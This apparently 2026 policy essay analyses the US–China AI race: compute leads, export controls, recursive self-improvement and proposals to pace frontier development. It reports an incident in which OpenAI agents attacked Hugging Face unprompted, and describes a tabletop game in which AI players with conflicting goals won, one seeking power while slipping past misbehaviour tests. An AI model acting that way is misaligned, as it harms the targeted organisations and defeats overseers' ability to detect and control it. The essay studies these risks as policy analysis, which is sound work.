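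Like Pericles, Anthropic is confident in its own side. Its paper lists four fronts of competition, including keeping a country politically stable while AI disrupts its economy, but then sets that front aside. Anthropic credits American companies with a "colossal capital advantage", and in its good scenario for 2028, AI brings unprecedented growth. In neither of its scenarios have investors in America lost patience or towns refused to host data centres.

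The company would profit from the policies it recommends. It sells closed models that compete with cheaper Chinese ones, and its proposals would restrict Chinese access to chips and American models while promoting American AI abroad. In September, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) described Anthropic as winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares, with talk of a $30 trillion market. These interests don't make the company's argument wrong, but they give readers a reason to ask which futures it had no incentive to describe.

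### American growth as an assumption

Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, published in August, argues against the belief that the United States can lock in its lead through chips, cloud computing and models. Rhodium divides AI into eight layers, from raw materials and energy up to connected devices and software, and uses market shares to score the American-led bloc and China on each. The usual focus on chips and models makes the United States look stronger than it is, because it leaves out the layers where China is strongest. China controls much of the supply of critical minerals, magnets and batteries, so it could hold up American production of robots and self-driving vehicles.

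China competes competently in this account. It is short of compute and spreads cheap open-weight models through its economy. Its government wants AI agents, applications and devices to exceed 70 percent penetration by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, though Rhodium finds these targets too vague to measure. China's weak point is its need for foreign customers. Rhodium therefore wants the United States and its partners to agree on network standards that keep out untrusted Chinese equipment, and to pool their demand so their firms can match China's scale.

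That plan would work against a capable China, but it relies on optimism about American diplomacy instead of American chip design. The United States would have to hold together a coalition stretching from Mexico to South Korea, and Rhodium acknowledges that these countries differ in their attitudes to China.

Rhodium also identifies power supply and transmission as the main limit on new data centres outside China. Public opposition could tighten that limit, and the firm describes a growing backlash against data centres before November's midterm elections. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, treats that hostility as largely an outlet for wider economic fears, though he accepts in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI companies should cover the rises in electricity prices that they cause. If he is right about the source of the hostility, covering those rises won't be enough to end the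 backlash.

The evidence about capital is thinner. In September Karpf credited Anthropic with only two consecutive profitable quarters. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that the company's shares dipped below their $83 offer price soon after the sale in November, but recovered to almost $99 by the end of the month. One volatile share price is weak evidence of whether investors will pay for another four years of construction. Rhodium's August report describes a slower pressure, with American businesses moving routine work to cheap open-weight models, many of them Chinese. Chinese success could therefore reduce the revenue that was supposed to pay for American growth, so a planner who treated the two as independent would be too optimistic.

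A shortfall in American compute can cancel the benefit of strict controls. If Chinese production succeeds and American compute ends up 40 percent lower than Rhodium projects, strict enforcement produces a threefold lead, the same lead that looser controls would have produced with American growth on schedule.

### What a lead of a few months is worth

A short lead can be nearly worthless or nearly decisive, depending on how fast AI speeds up its own development. If American companies are three months ahead of Chinese companies and progress is steady, the gap never amounts to more than three months of ordinary improvement. But if AI makes research ten times faster once it reaches a certain level, the American companies will reach that level first and make thirty months' worth of progress at the old pace before the Chinese companies get there. The same three-month lead then produces a gap in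 ability ten times as wide.

Whether a three-month lead matters depends on what the leader can do in that time. It might find and fix weaknesses in its own networks, or disable the rival's programme. But factories and armies take years to change, and the rival could catch up before the leader had made much use of its better systems.

Rhodium's December report describes two sides in this dispute. Anthropic and many hawks think the United States has a limited time to use its compute lead before AI can build its successors unaided. Nvidia's Jensen Huang and others see this recursive self-improvement as another step in normal development. Neither side is a very reliable source, because each holds a view that suits what it sells.

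The best available measurement falls between them. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio 2026) describes a report that Anthropic commissioned from METR, which evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two, and attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to AI assistance, with substantial uncertainty. At double the old pace, a three-month lead equals six months of earlier progress, which is useful but hardly decisive. Anthropic redacted the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it might help competitors. The yearly figure may understate the current speed, because Amodei says progress has sped up drastically since about the summer.

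More compute can widen the lead further by speeding up research. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) estimates that a leading American laboratory with 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart might do research about 1.9 times as fast. This implies that research speed grows roughly with the square root of compute. Crudely assuming the same rule holds for whole countries, a 17-fold compute lead would make American research about 4 times as fast as China's, a 5-fold lead 2.2 times and a 3-fold lead 1.7 times. Strict enforcement would raise that multiple by nearly 2 if Chinese production fell short of expectations and by about 0.5 if it succeeded.

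Parrack also warns that an American lead is illusory as long as China can steal models or copy them through distillation. Either would close the gap in ability overnight, however quickly the United States had opened it.

### What the winner would do next

In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, the writer Gwern Branwen asks supporters of racing to assume that they have won. In this scenario, the United States develops AI as capable as people a year or two before China. Its success shows that such AI is possible, and China declares an emergency and starts catching up. The United States could then sabotage Chinese laboratories, bomb them, placate China with a licence, or enjoy a year of very fast growth before facing a rival with the same technology. Gwern suspects that governments would avoid the hard choices and choose an easier stopgap.

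The American nuclear monopoly supports that suspicion. It lasted four years, and Washington did not use it to stop the Soviet bomb.

Anthropic argues that a lead of 12 to 24 months gives democracies time to set rules for AI, attracts allies and talent, and gives the United States leverage over China. In its favorable scenario for 2028, the lead also keeps growing, so China never catches up. That holds only if early advantages compound and China can't close the gap by copying. If progress is gradual, Anthropic still has to explain why China would keep following rules written in 2028 once it had similar systems in 2030.

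### Spending the lead on safety

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes using some of the American lead to slow down. His reasons are the speed of recent progress and an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He first wants outside evaluators placed in every leading company, then an agreement among companies in democracies to limit the pace of development, and finally an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, and that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice the American lead.

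On 30 November, Amodei (2026) added a proposal for a legal waiting period in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Companies could not use a much more capable new model to improve later ones for the first 60 to 90 days. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version and has put off its next large training run by at least six weeks. Amodei still rejects a complete pause and wants to keep export controls while negotiating with China.

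Researchers at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, have estimated how much time such measures would gain. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the waiting-period and training-run figures, and *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives the last figure.

| Measure | What it would delay | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week postponement of one training run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
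| 14-day waiting period throughout | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 60–90 day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 15 percent cap on compute for improving AI, from January 2027 | Runaway self-improvement | About a year |

These figures come from one group's models, and Lifland stresses how uncertain the waiting-period estimates are. Still, if China kept going at the same speed, the longer waiting period would use up most of the three-month lead that Raschka estimates, and the cap would cause a delay several times as long as that lead.

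AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because the Chinese companies would have less capable American models to copy. If China lost one month for every two that the Americans gave up, a two-month delay would shorten the US lead by only one month. This argument relies on a Chinese weakness, because it assumes that Chinese laboratories couldn't make up the difference with their own ideas. A planner should ask what happens if they can.

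Parrack gives a different reason why the United States could slow down. He thinks having nine times as much compute as China matters much more than a few months' lead in research. If China put half its compute into research, one American laboratory could match that amount, and the United States would still have 17 times as much as China for everything else. The same calculation gives 33 times with Rhodium's highest ratio, but only 5 times with its lowest. So the argument for pacing is also weakest where American controls are loose and Chinese factories do well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, but considers Anthropic's safety standards woefully inadequate.

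Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than any American lead, and so would require an agreement with China. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that Beijing will not sign one that keeps it permanently in second place, and that Washington should be ready to threaten China's trade to get a mutual deal. Anthropic expects talks to go best when the American lead is large. Salib and Anthropic could both be right about Beijing's willingness to talk, but if a large American lead persuaded China to negotiate, ending that lead would be what China most wanted from a deal.

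### Exercises with a competent China

The author of a written scenario decides what both countries do, so the rival never does anything the author hasn't thought of. In a policy exercise, somebody else plays the rival.

The AI Futures Project explores such scenarios in a tabletop game. Players act as governments, AI companies, safety researchers and AI systems. The player controlling the AIs draws the AIs' goals at random, and some of these goals conflict with what the developers wanted. In one game, the American government was more worried about AI and more competent than the designers expect it to be in reality. It led an international agreement to pause AI development, and the humans won easily.

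In another game, China was the competent player that feared losing control of AI, and it also refused to accept American dominance. The other players behaved roughly as the designers expect their real counterparts to. This time the AIs won easily. China wanted a treaty but had little to offer the American government, which was ahead and not worried. Even Brazil, a trading partner, was afraid to support China's proposal. American laboratories tested for flagrant misbehaviour, so they missed an AI that sought power while keeping to certain ethical limits.

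This result is awkward for a planner in Washington. Everyone lost because the country with the leverage did not take the shared danger seriously, even though the Chinese player did and made few obvious mistakes. But the game started only about nine months before superintelligence, which left China very little time. One person involved thought a bolder Chinese player might have won by pressing for a deal early.

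*Intelligence Rising* is a similar, older game in which teams represent governments and AI companies and choose policies and research over several rounds. In a published review of 43 games they ran over four years, its facilitators reported that races made the game world less stable. International agreements often emerged and then came under strain, and poor cybersecurity or a sudden crisis could change the course of a game.

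The facilitators of the 43 games were looking for recurring patterns rather than testing one change at a time, so the games can't be treated as a statistical sample. The facilitators also judged the consequences of the players' moves. If the people running a game believe that races are dangerous, racing will tend to end badly in it, and running more games will repeat that belief without adding evidence for it. The AI Futures games have the same limitation, and there were only two of them. To measure the effect of a competent China, organisers would have to run one scenario dozens of times, assign the competent player at random and keep everything else fixed, and the results would still only show how people behave under the organisers' rules.

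Exercises are better at revealing moves a planner has overlooked. In the game with the competent China, missile strikes destroyed data centres that held much of the world's compute, which immediately made Taiwan's chip factories more important. If the world had 100 units of compute and Taiwan made 4 more each month, strikes that destroyed 60 units would raise a month of Taiwanese production from 4 percent of the world's stock to 10 percent. None of Rhodium's four ratios for 2030 includes such an attack, and a 17-fold lead in compute before the strikes would be of little use to a country that then lost most of its data centres.
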